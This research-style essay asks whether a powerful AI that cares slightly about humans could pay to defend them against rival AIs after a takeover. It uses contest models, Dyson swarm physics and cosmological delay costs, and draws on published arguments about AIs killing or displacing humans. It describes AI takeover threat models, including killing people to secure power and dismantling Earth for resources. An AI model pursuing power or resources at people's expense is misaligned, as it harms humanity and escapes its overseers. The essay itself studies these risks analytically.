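# The cost of defending humans from other AI systems compared with the cost of sustaining them

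## The claim that human survival is cheap, and the cost it leaves out

Some researchers expect that AI systems far more capable than people will one day control most of the world's industry, energy and weapons. They disagree about whether humans would survive if those systems did not share human goals. One hopeful argument is that food, warmth and a habitable planet for eight billion people would take a tiny part of the resources such systems could command, so an AI with even a faint preference for human survival would provide them, much as a rich country pays for a few nature reserves.

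This answer usually assumes a single AI in charge, or a group of AIs that act as one. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who have modelled how many such systems are likely to exist, call that outcome unipolar. In a multipolar outcome, several AIs hold great power and none can simply overrule the others. An argument based on how few resources humans need is harder to make in that case. Some of the AIs may care slightly about humans and others not at all, and the ones that don't care may have uses for the planet.

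A *caring AI* is a powerful AI that gives human survival some weight, possibly very little, among its goals. A *rival* is another powerful AI that gives human survival no weight and could use Earth's matter, sunlight or position. The caring AI's *level of care*, written V_g, is the largest share of its resources that it would give up so that humans survive. An AI with a V_g of one in a million would give up as much as a millionth of its resources to keep humans alive, but no more.

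Keeping humans alive can impose three kinds of cost on that AI. *Sustenance cost* is the energy, food and habitat people need when nobody attacks them, plus whatever the AI could have done with Earth had it not left the planet alone. *Protection cost* is what it takes to stop other AIs from killing humans or taking what humans live on. *Containment cost* is what it takes to stop humans from threatening the AI, for instance by building a rival AI.

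As an AI grows stronger, containing any threat from humans gets easier, but protecting humans from other AIs doesn't necessarily. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that an AI without total dominance would be "(at least) slightly threatened by humans" and might kill most of them to make its hold on power safer. That motive weakens as the AI pulls ahead. According to the online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, ensuring humanity's survival takes few resources once the AIs' advantage is large enough to cover any danger humans might pose later. A lead over humans doesn't make protection easier in the same way, because a rival AI may be growing just as fast as the one that cares about humans.

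### The argument and its unstated premise

Written out, the argument from price has three premises:

1. Keeping humans alive takes a tiny share of a powerful AI's resources.
2. At least one powerful AI would give up that share.
3. If it does, humans live.

The first premise is fairly sound, at least for sustaining humans: Greenblatt guesses that even preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Most disagreement is about the second. Hardly anyone states the third, but this omission does no harm when one AI holds all the power, because if that AI decides to spare the Earth, nobody else can boil its oceans. The AI might still fail in the attempt, and Greenblatt allows that a mind could have a very small preference and never act on it. Otherwise, humans survive if the AI decides to commit the resources.

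With several AIs the two come apart. The caring AI can pay the whole sustenance cost, leave Earth out of its own plans, and then watch a rival dismantle the planet. By sparing humans it has removed one threat to them, namely itself. To keep them alive it may also have to hold off the others, and the test it has to pass changes accordingly. The cheapness argument asks whether

V_g ≥ sustenance cost,

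with both sides measured as shares of the caring AI's resources. Once rivals can interfere, the condition becomes

V_g ≥ sustenance cost + protection cost,

leaving containment aside on the assumption that the AI is far ahead of humans. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Let V_g be a billionth and the sustenance cost a tenth of a billionth. The AI can feed and house humanity ten times over. If defending Earth would take one percent of its resources, though, its care falls short by a factor of ten million. Several caring AIs could split the bill, but it would take a great many of them to close a gap that size.

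A larger number of AIs has opposite effects on the second and third premises, because it raises both the chance that some AI is willing to sustain humans and the chance that humans need protection from another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single AI wins out, there is a one in ten chance that it is aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that people would be safer in that case. Similarly, if twenty AIs each have an independent ten percent chance of caring slightly about humans, the probability that at least one cares is about 88 percent, while the probability that at least one does not is practically 100 percent. Developers who train their systems in similar ways would probably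 get similar systems, so independence is a generous assumption and the real figures would be less lopsided.

People who argue that sustaining humans would take few resources sometimes say it would be enough for a tiny fraction of AIs to care a tiny amount. That is true if humans need only the AIs' willingness to sustain them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned, and they warn that people could still end up as a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AIs. Whether there is a critical mass depends on how much power the AIs on the human side have. The friendly AIs they describe are also fully aligned, so they would presumably devote a great deal of resources to keeping people safe, which would make them much stronger allies than AIs that care at the level of one part in a billion.

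### The debate since 2023

In April 2023 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published an essay called "But why would the AI kill us?" He argued that an AI indifferent to people would still have a use for the matter and energy they depend on. A second essay that year, "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", argued that not every intelligent mind comes to care about other beings by default.

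Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied in the comments under the second essay. He thought AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, but he objected to the near-certainty that everyone would die. He suggested measuring an AI's kindness by the resources it would devote to helping weak agents get what they want, which is very close to V_g. He reckoned that humanity would collectively devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting any weak agents that happened to exist. He took Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, to be confident that an AI would use less than a trillionth. That would make AIs a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and he saw no argument strong enough to support such confidence. He did not think humans had to die at all if an AI devoted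 a billionth of its resources to helping weak agents.

If Christiano is right about how few resources human survival would take, even a very small preference for keeping humans alive could decide whether they survive, so the important question is whether V_g is tiny or exactly zero. Soares agreed that an AI that used even a trillionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of weak agents "in precisely the right way" would leave current humans a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that AIs would find that way.

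Yudkowsky's "ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth" (September 2024) disputes the idea that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would leave Earth its sunlight because the rest of the solar system is so large. He and Soares restated the case in 2025 on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* They observe that keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would also be a negligible expense, but almost nobody does it, because a negligible expense still needs a reason. They add that sparing Earth would take deliberate effort. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would by default leave too little sunlight to keep plants growing and the climate stable, and infrared radiation from the collectors would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it carefully.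 These arguments bear mainly on the second premise, since Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such an AI could save humanity but argue that it won't want to.

Greenblatt's 2025 notes are more quantitative, though he describes them as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He separates three ways a takeover could kill people: the AIs might kill to win or keep power, destroy the conditions for human life as a by-product of industrial growth, or actively want humans dead or altered beyond recognition. A tiny preference for human survival is likely to help much only with the second. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and about 20 percent likely that a small motivation would not be enough, so the chance that it is both present and sufficient is roughly 70 percent. After accounting for the other causes of death and the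 chance of stronger motives, he estimates that a takeover would carry about a 25 percent chance of extinction and kill around half of all people in expectation.

Both Christiano and Greenblatt make an exception for conflict or competition. Christiano expected deaths on the scale of billions to come from "rapid industrialization and conflict". Greenblatt lists the case of AIs that cannot coordinate to end an industrial race, where sparing humans might take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources.

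Greenblatt comes closest to addressing the cost of defending humans when he discusses AIs that do not want to expand quickly. He says their restraint would not save anyone if other AIs did want fast growth, unless the AIs coordinated or some of them were "actively fighting" the ones that were expanding. He does not estimate the cost of that fighting, and it cannot be derived from his 20 percent figure, which also covers AIs too impatient to accept any delay and AIs that make mistakes.

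### Whether AIs would care at all

Soares and Yudkowsky think the size of the budget is mostly beside the point, because they doubt there would be one. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website, argues that an AI would have to care about people in a very specific way to give them a future they would choose. An AI that cared about something close to human welfare could still fail to do so. It might care about people "getting what they want" and grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Or it might keep humans but edit them to suit its other preferences, as a conservation-minded person might edit parasites out of nature.

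Another objection is that an AI could care slightly about humans and still spend nothing on them. A reader raised this under a forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, arguing that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending one percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that mildly liked having humans around might still prefer an extra galaxy, even if the galaxy were only a billionth of what it could reach. Greenblatt answered that this describes a slight preference, whereas by slight caring he meant caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He accepted that an AI concerned purely with the final arrangement of matter would not care in his sense.

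The reader's valid point about how minds might work weakens the inference that an AI with some fondness for humans will give up resources for them. It does not affect V_g, which is already defined as a share the AI would actually give up. For the same reason, the AI's motive matters little. A commenter in the forum discussion *Confusion in What mildest scenario do you consider doom?* passes on the suggestion that one superintelligence could spare humans to show others that it will cooperate, and that doing so would take few resources. An AI with that motive would set aside resources for human survival just as a fond one would, at least while the signal was worth sending.

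Whether such budgets will exist depends on training and the kinds of minds it produces, and remains an open question. What a budget could buy is a separate question that has had far less attention. Someone who agrees with Christiano on everything else can still ask it. He argued that competition would hardly weed out tiny amounts of kindness, because they use so few of an AI's resources. That seems right even where defending humans takes a lot of resources, since an AI never gives up more than its V_g. If a defence required more than that, the AI would decline to provide it, lose nothing by declining, and leave the humans to the rival.

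Whether a slight preference for human survival is enough to protect humans depends on the protection cost, which might follow rivals' power, the value of what they want, or neither. If the defender has to match any attack its rivals could make on Earth, protection might take a sizeable part of its whole economy, far more than a slight preference would justify. But a rival that stood to gain only a billionth of its resources from Earth would have little reason to spend more than that on taking it, so the defender might only need to make an attack unprofitable. Distance, the technology of attack, or defences the defender maintains for its own sake could also affect the cost more than either factor.

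## What humans need, and what a rival would gain by taking it

The cost of sustaining humans depends on what the caring AI wants to preserve. It could house people in shelters and use the rest of the planet for its own industry. It could leave Earth alone, with its sunlight, oceans and forests. Or it could scan people's brains and run their minds on computers (uploading). The same physical quantities also help estimate the prize, V_r, which is what a rival would gain by taking Earth, as a share of the rival's own resources.

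### Shelters, a sunlit Earth and uploads

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, as Yudkowsky and Soares work out on the If Anyone Builds It website. To turn that into a share, compare it with the power of the Sun. The International Astronomical Union sets standard values for such calculations, and the IAU's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) lists the Sun's output as 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing the first number by the second gives

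800 × 10⁹ W ÷ 3.828 × 10²⁶ W ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵,

or two parts in a million billion.

The 100 watts cover only the energy in people's food. Growing that food under lamps, cleaning the air and heating the shelters would take much more, but even a hundredfold increase would bring the total to only 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts. That is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output, so an AI that controlled a star could run today's entire human economy on a tiny fraction of the star's energy.

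A sunlit Earth is a much larger item. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with area πR², where R is its radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². Earth therefore intercepts

πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d²

of the total. With a radius of 6,378 kilometres and a distance of 149.6 million kilometres, the result is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. In absolute terms it is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than 200,000 times what human bodies need. Nearly all of that energy warms the ground, drives the weather and feeds other living things, and an AI that cared only about human bodies could dispense with most of it.

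In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt roughly estimates that uploads would take around a trillionth, possibly less, of all the resources AIs could eventually reach. This isn't directly comparable to the shelter figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is a share of one star's power. By Ord's estimate, AIs could eventually reach between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. A trillionth of that is at least a billion stars, more than eight billion minds would need to run on. Greenblatt's figure comes mostly from the time an AI would lose while it scanned everyone.

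On a like-for-like basis, Greenblatt ranks uploading people as needing the fewest resources, followed by keeping physical humans in shelters and then keeping Earth intact. The options that need fewer resources also preserve less. An AI with a very small resource budget might boil the oceans and keep people indoors, or upload them whether or not they agreed. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection.

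### The cost of delay

Time has a price because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are receding, and beyond a certain distance not even light that left Earth today could ever catch up with them. Ord calls the region inside that limit the affectable universe. Its radius is now about 16.5 billion light-years, measured in a way that factors out the expansion, and it shrinks by about one light-year every year. Since volume varies with the cube of the radius, the yearly loss of volume is

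3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5 billion.

Around 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and about three of them pass out of reach each year. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of them.

Greenblatt thinks that keeping physical humans alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Ord's rate supports Greenblatt's guess that the loss is well under a billionth of long-run resources. At that rate, a month's delay loses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of those resources, a year's delay loses 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and losing a full billionth would take five years. Even if leaving Earth intact forced an AI to do most of its early building in space and delayed it by three years, the loss would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A trillionth corresponds to a delay of a little under two days, so Greenblatt's figure for uploads assumes that the scanning barely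 delays expansion.

These numbers assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. They also assume a speed for the AI's spacecraft, but the proportions barely change with that speed, at least between 2 percent of the speed of light and light speed.

The other assumption, patience, is much more fragile. An AI that valued resources five percent less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.4 percent of the total value from one month's delay, millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt makes an exception for impatient AIs, meaning any that would count a month's delay as losing much more than a millionth of the value, but a discount of only about a thousandth of one percent per year is enough to reach a millionth. He adds that most impatient AIs would be less likely to take over, because they would care less about distant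 rewards and be readier to make deals with humans. Even so, the figure of less than a billionth for Earth holds only for AIs that hardly mind waiting. It also leaves out the case in which a competitor uses the lost month to pull ahead.

### Leaving Earth lit inside a Dyson swarm

An AI that wanted most of the Sun's energy would probably build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If the AI had to give up only Earth's share of the light, sparing Earth would reduce the swarm's output by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. In practice, it would have to give up more because of the swarm's geometry.

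In a note on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that collectors between Earth and the Sun have to orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap that kept Earth lit would have to follow the planet while the collectors moved past it. They think this is physically possible but not easy to set up. At Mercury's distance, for example, a collector circles the Sun in 88 days and would overtake Earth about every 116 days. Each time, it would have to turn edge-on to the Sun to let the light through, for up to six or seven hours.

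The gap would also have to be far wider than Earth. Because the Sun appears as a disc rather than a point, an opening at Mercury's distance that left the whole disc visible from Earth would be about 860,000 kilometres across, 67 times Earth's diameter. It would let through about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light, roughly 30,000 times the amount that reaches Earth. Collectors farther out could catch most of the light that misses Earth. Without them, an AI that kept Earth sunlit would give up far more sunlight than the planet receives.

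Heat is a harder problem. Collectors eventually radiate as infrared any energy they do not store or send away. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit used all its energy locally and radiated evenly in every direction, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. With sunlight still coming through the gap, Earth would receive roughly twice as much energy as it does now. Temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy absorbed, so Earth's absolute temperature would rise by a factor of about 1.19, or roughly 50 degrees Celsius. To prevent that, the AI would have to aim the waste heat away from Earth.

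An AI could avoid the gap by building farther out. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated that a sphere of solar panels could leave Earth habitable and stay cool enough to work efficiently only if it extended beyond Earth's orbit. His example is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which uses 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. It would generate 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. Panels at that distance never block Earth's light, but because sunlight is weaker there, they need about thirty times the area to catch as much of it as panels at Mercury's distance.

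How much an AI would mind these constraints depends on what it wants the energy for. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated in *Eternity in six hours* that launching self-copying probes towards every reachable galaxy would take at most about six hours of the Sun's output, if each probe delivered a 30-gram payload. Leaving Earth its share of sunlight would lengthen that launch by about ten microseconds. Making the swarm of solar collectors one percent smaller for Earth's sake would add less than four minutes. An AI that planned to stay and use the Sun's power here would lose that one percent, about 20 million times the sunlight Earth intercepts, for as long as the Sun shone.

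### How much Earth is worth

A rival could take whatever sunlight a caring AI leaves for Earth. If the rival already controlled the rest of the Sun's output, taking Earth's share would increase its resources by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The proportional gain is larger if several AIs share the Sun, because each starts with less. A rival with a thousandth of the Sun's output would increase its resources by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷.

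A rival would seem to gain more from Earth's matter. Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, which a rival looking for iron and silicon would turn to first. Its mass is 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms, about 0.2 percent of the total for the eight planets. Jupiter accounts for 71 percent, but it is mostly hydrogen and helium, and lifting a kilogram off it takes nearly thirty times the energy needed on Earth.

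A rival might have little use for that half. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm needs only Mercury, which has about a twentieth of Earth's mass. They imagine starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Machines mine the planet and turn the material into collectors, which beam back power for more mining. If each round of processing takes five years and half the planet is usable, the machines finish taking Mercury apart in 31 years. Spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, half the planet's mass comes to nearly four kilograms per square metre, which is ample for thin mirrors. Mercury is also much easier to dismantle than Earth, because lifting a kilogram off it takes about 9 megajoules instead of about 63. Completely overcoming Mercury's gravity would take little more than an hour of the Sun's entire output, compared with about a week for Earth's.

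Other designs need more material. Mercury could not supply the panels for Peters's partial sphere, because by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures it contains about 10²³ kilograms of silicate rock, and only part of that is silicon. Venus is uninhabited and has more than four-fifths of Earth's mass, which would be enough. A rival would find Earth's matter hard to replace only if it had run out of other rock or could not wait to reach it.

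An AI just starting out might well be unable to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would begin on Earth, where it could boil off the oceans as coolant and turn matter into probes. A rival whose industry used as much power as humanity does now would multiply its supply about 14,000 times by capturing all of Earth's sunlight, so V_r would be 14,000 instead of a fraction of a billionth. V_r would then halve each time the rival's power use doubled. Its industry would use as much power as Earth receives from the Sun after about 14 doublings, and as much as the Sun produces after about 45.

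Earth would be worth almost nothing to a rival that had spread across the galaxy. Ord puts the luminosity of the Milky Way at 4 × 10³⁷ watts and the power available in the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ of the first and 4 × 10⁻³⁰ of the second.

| | Item | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustenance | Food energy for 8 billion people | Sun's output | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
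| Sustenance | Sunlight reaching Earth | Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sustenance | Uploads (rough guess) | All long-run resources | 10⁻¹² or less |
| Delay | One month | Affectable universe | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Delay | One year | Affectable universe | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Prize | Earth's sunlight | Humanity's present power use | about 14,000 times |
| Prize | Earth's mass | Four rocky planets | about 50% |
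| Prize | Earth's mass | Eight planets | about 0.2% |
| Prize | Earth's sunlight | Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Prize | Earth's sunlight | Milky Way's starlight | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |

The prize also depends on what the caring AI is protecting. If people live in shelters or on computers away from Earth, a caring AI could let the rival have the planet, and the rival would then gain very little by attacking the people. To keep humans on a living Earth, the caring AI would have to hold everything in the prize rows of the table.

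### Whether a tiny share is a small sacrifice

A billionth of the affectable universe is about twenty galaxies, so even a tiny share is a lot to give up. The reader who compared human survival to cheap apples made this point in the comments on the Redwood Research notes. The reader argued that a slight preference for human survival would matter only if the AI also had, for example, a strong taste for variety or diminishing returns, so that each additional galaxy was worth less to it than the one before.

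Suppose an AI would give up exactly one star to keep humans alive. While it owns a single star, its level of care V_g is 1. Once it expects to own 10²² stars, V_g is 10⁻²², and it would not accept even a day's delay for humans' sake, because it would lose billions of stars. It would still give up one star for humans, so in that sense it cares about them as much as before.

Another commenter made a similar point about computing power. Matter might one day support at least 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram. If a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs a hundred times that mass to live on, that mass could instead perform about 10³⁹ operations each second. The commenter estimates that all existing computers would need 3 billion years to match one second of that computation.

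Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. Someone who cares slightly, in his sense, might be willing to give a billionth of their resources to a cause and would stay willing after learning that they are far richer than they thought. He distinguishes this from putting a fixed value on the cause, so that the share given shrinks as wealth grows. He thinks people often show the first kind of caring. Even fairly utilitarian people, he suggests, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little.

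The objector answered that people behave this way because they respond weakly to very large numbers, and that an advanced AI would be unlikely to share a habit that would damage its general abilities. Greenblatt did not think it obvious that advanced minds would value resources in strict proportion to quantity. In the same discussion, he estimated a chance of about 35 percent that AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. At Ord's rate, a ten-billionth is equivalent to six months of delay.

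Greenblatt's examples show that proportional caring is possible and that humans have something like it. They are weak evidence about what training will produce in an AI, and his own 35 percent reflects that. But an AI that counts every galaxy might still spare humans for other reasons. Ord argues that although a year's delay loses three galaxies, "for most purposes it is the relative scale that matters", because waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved a civilisation's chance of success by one part in 5 billion. If keeping humans alive improved an AI's chance of achieving its other goals by that much, a year's delay could be worthwhile for the AI even if it did not care about humans at all.

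The same reasoning applies to the rival. Earth receives only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, but a rival that valued every additional watt would still take the planet whenever the gain exceeded the resources needed to take it. Those resources could be very small if nobody defended Earth.

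## Does protection cost follow the rival's power or the value of Earth?

Economists normally use a *contest model* to work out how much two sides will spend on a fight. Each side's chance of winning depends on what both spend, and each side chooses the amount that leaves it best off given the other's choice. Gordon Tullock set out the best-known version in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which means spending money and effort to win privileges such as a monopoly. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, observed that wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns have the same structure.

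The formulas come from the field of Tullock and Hirshleifer, who were not writing about AI. Applying the formulas to a caring AI and a rival is an extrapolation, and so is every resulting figure for AIs. The extrapolation also keeps the usual assumptions that each side knows what the other stands to gain, cares only about its average result, and fights once.

### A fight over Earth alone

Suppose a caring AI spends g on defending Earth and a rival spends r on attacking it. Both amounts are shares of an AI's total resources. For now the two AIs are equally rich, so a billionth of one is worth as much as a billionth of the other. Humans survive with probability

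p = kg ÷ (kg + r).

Here k is the *exchange ratio*, the amount an attacker must spend to offset one unit of the defender's spending. If k is 3, the odds are even when the attacker spends three times as much as the defender. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) expresses the same advantage as the defender's chance of winning when both sides spend equally. A defender that would win nine out of ten such fights has a k of 9.

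Human survival is worth V_g to the caring AI, so it chooses g to make pV_g − g as large as possible. It keeps spending until one more unit of defence adds only one unit to pV_g. Since an extra unit raises p at the rate kr ÷ (kg + r)², the AI stops where

krV_g ÷ (kg + r)² = 1.

The rival gains V_r if the defence fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. By the same reasoning it stops where

kgV_r ÷ (kg + r)² = 1.

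Both left-hand sides equal 1, so rV_g = gV_r. The two AIs therefore spend in proportion to what each has at stake. Replacing r with gV_r ÷ V_g in the formula for p gives

p = kV_g ÷ (kV_g + V_r),

and the same replacement in either stopping condition gives the caring AI's spending:

g = kV_g²V_r ÷ (kV_g + V_r)².

Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives general formulas for contestants with unequal stakes and costs. They reduce to these two when a unit of effective defence costs the caring AI 1/k.

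The second formula is easier to interpret when rearranged as g = p²V_r ÷ k. Since p is always below 1, the caring AI never spends more than V_r ÷ k. If attack and defence are equally effective, this limit equals Earth's value to the rival, and a better exchange ratio lowers it.

The rival's total wealth does not appear in the formulas. A billionaire has no more reason than anyone else to pay eleven pounds for a ten-pound note, and a rival that owns a galaxy has no more reason than a poorer one to spend heavily on a small patch of sunlight. If the rival is a thousand times richer than the caring AI, Earth's sunlight is a thousandth as large a share of the rival's resources, but any given share of those resources is worth a thousand times as much. The absolute value of the sunlight is therefore the same, and so is the amount worth spending on it. The formulas still hold when the two AIs differ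 in wealth, as long as both stakes are measured in the same units.

The rival's power does matter if Earth's value to it grows with its wealth. A rival that wanted Earth for its position, and would always give up a thousandth of its resources to get it, would be ten times as hard to hold off after growing tenfold. The caring AI's own growth can have the opposite effect. If it would always give up a fixed share of its resources to keep humans alive, that amount grows with its wealth, while the sunlight reaching Earth stays the same. Growth doesn't help in this way if the AI would give up only a fixed amount, such as one star.

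### What a billionth of care buys

Suppose an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive, and k is 1. If each AI's resources equal the Sun's whole output and the rival wants only Earth's sunlight, V_r is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and humans have about a 69 percent chance of surviving. The caring AI spends 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources, less than a quarter of what it was willing to give up.

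The AI accepts a 31 percent chance of losing everyone, though it has the resources for more defence. Each extra unit of defence adds less safety than the one before, and an AI that cares so little soon reaches the point where the next unit isn't worth it. The odds of survival are kV_g to V_r, so with k at 1, a 99 percent chance of survival requires V_g to be 99 times V_r.

| What the rival would gain | V_r | Survival chance if V_g is a billionth | V_g needed for 99% |
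|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, when each AI's resources equal the Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 69% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Earth's sunlight, when each AI has a thousandth as much | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Earth's mass, when each AI's resources equal the mass of the eight planets | 0.2% | 0.00005% | 20% |

The last row probably overstates Earth's value to a rival, because a rival that needed rock could dismantle Mercury or Venus without a fight. Earth is worth only how much better it is than the next best source. Where the row does apply, an AI would have to value human survival at a fifth of everything it owned to make people 99 percent safe.

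Even the 69 percent is too generous, since an AI that wins the fight still has to pay for sustenance. If it leaves Earth its sunlight, that takes 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources. Winning is then worth only 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to it, and the survival chance falls to 55 percent. When the rival wants exactly what humans use, and k is 1, the formula simplifies to

p = 1 − (sustenance cost ÷ V_g).

An AI that values humans just enough to cover the cost of sustaining them therefore spends nothing on defending them, and they die. If it values them at twice that cost, they have a 50 percent chance of surviving. For a 99 percent chance, it must value them at a hundred times that cost.

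More effective weapons can make up for weak motivation, because k and V_g affect the odds only through their product. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar finding by the economist Kyung Hwan Baik about contestants who differ in both strength and motivation. A k of 9 raises the 69 percent in the first row to 95 percent. In the last row, an AI with a V_g of a billionth would need a k of about 200 million to reach 99 percent.

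An AI's spending on defence is a poor guide to how safe humans are. Nti (1999) showed in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* that both contenders spend more when the underdog comes to value the prize more highly, but when the favourite does, it spends more and the underdog spends less. So as Earth becomes more valuable to the rival, the caring AI strengthens its defences while it is the favourite. Its spending peaks at a quarter of V_g, when the odds are even, and then falls. In the last row of the table, it spends about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its resources because it has all but given up, even though protecting humans would take far more.

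### Building the defence first

The same ceiling follows from the simpler rule that a rival will not attack if the attack would cost more than the prize is worth. Discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed is called *deterrence by denial*. In the contest model, the rival's first unit of spending brings in V_r ÷ (kg) units of expected gain. Once g reaches V_r ÷ k, even that first unit isn't worth spending, so the rival does not attack. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* contain the same threshold for two nations fighting over a resource.

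But if the two AIs choose at the same time, the caring AI never quite reaches the threshold. If it did and the rival stayed away, the caring AI could save resources by cutting its defences, which would give the rival a reason to return. Hirshleifer proved that with this kind of formula, peace is never stable when both sides choose at the same time, because either could take everything from an undefended opponent with the smallest attack.

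Deterrence works much better if the caring AI builds its defences first, where the rival can see them, and cannot quietly take them down again. The rival then chooses its best reply to a known g, which is r = √(kgV_r) − kg, and the survival chance comes to √(kg ÷ V_r). Turned round, this gives a price for each level of safety:

cost of survival chance p = p²V_r ÷ k.

A 50 percent chance of safety costs a quarter of the ceiling, a 90 percent chance costs 81 percent of it, and full deterrence costs all of it. The cost rises more steeply as p approaches 1, where the marginal cost is 2V_r ÷ k per unit of probability. An AI chooses full deterrence if V_g is at least that large. When k is 1, V_g therefore has to be only twice the prize, instead of 99 times the prize for 99 percent safety.

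The AI with a billionth of care just passes this test when the prize is Earth's sunlight, because V_g is 2.2 times V_r. It would use 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources for defences, and the rival would never attack. If the AI also has to leave Earth its sunlight, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the survival chance to 61 percent. Unless k is very high, moving first doesn't help an AI that cares far less than the prize is worth, because defences strong enough to keep the rival away would take more resources than it is willing to give up.

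Grossman and Kim's *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995) bases a model of property on the difference between fortifications and offensive weapons. It focuses on whether an economy could settle into a state where nobody puts resources into offensive weapons and every claim to property is completely secure. Their related *Predation and Accumulation* (1995) follows a family of potential victims over generations. The early generations tolerate some predation, but a later one becomes so insecure that it builds enough fortifications to stop it. Its property is then safe, but it accumulates productive capital more slowly than the earlier generations did. A caring AI would likewise accumulate productive capital more slowly if it kept Earth's defences at full strength against an attack that never came.

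Moving first also works only if the rival believes in the defences. A rival that underestimated k might attack anyway, and one that overestimated it might be deterred by much less than V_r ÷ k. The model assumes that each side knows everything about the other, so it leaves out both errors.

### War over everything

In all these cases the loser keeps everything except Earth. Hirshleifer and others also studied a harsher contest, in which the winner takes everything both sides produced. In the version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas present, each side starts with resources R, turns G of them into weapons and puts the rest into production. Each side's chance of winning depends on their ratio of weapons, raised to a power m that measures how decisive extra weapons are.

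If both sides are alike, they end up with equal weapons and even odds, and the combined output is 2(R − G). A little more weaponry raises a side's chance of winning at the rate m ÷ 4G. It also reduces the output by the same amount, which matters to that side only if it wins, so half the time. The gain and the loss balance when

(m ÷ 4G) × 2(R − G) = 1/2,

which gives

G = R × m ÷ (m + 1).

When m is 1, each side spends half its wealth on weapons. Doubling both sides' wealth therefore doubles their spending on weapons, so in this contest the cost of protection does follow power.

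When wealth is unequal, the poorer side has to spend a larger share of its wealth on defense. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that two equally productive sides still build equal amounts of weaponry, each spending m ÷ (m + 1) of the two sides' average wealth. If m is 1 and the rival is twice as rich as the caring AI, the caring AI has to spend three-quarters of its resources on weapons and the rival three-eighths. If the rival is three times as rich, the caring AI has to spend everything. It still has an even chance of winning, a result that Hirshleifer named the paradox of power in 1991. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the paradox may not hold when each side's output has diminishing returns.

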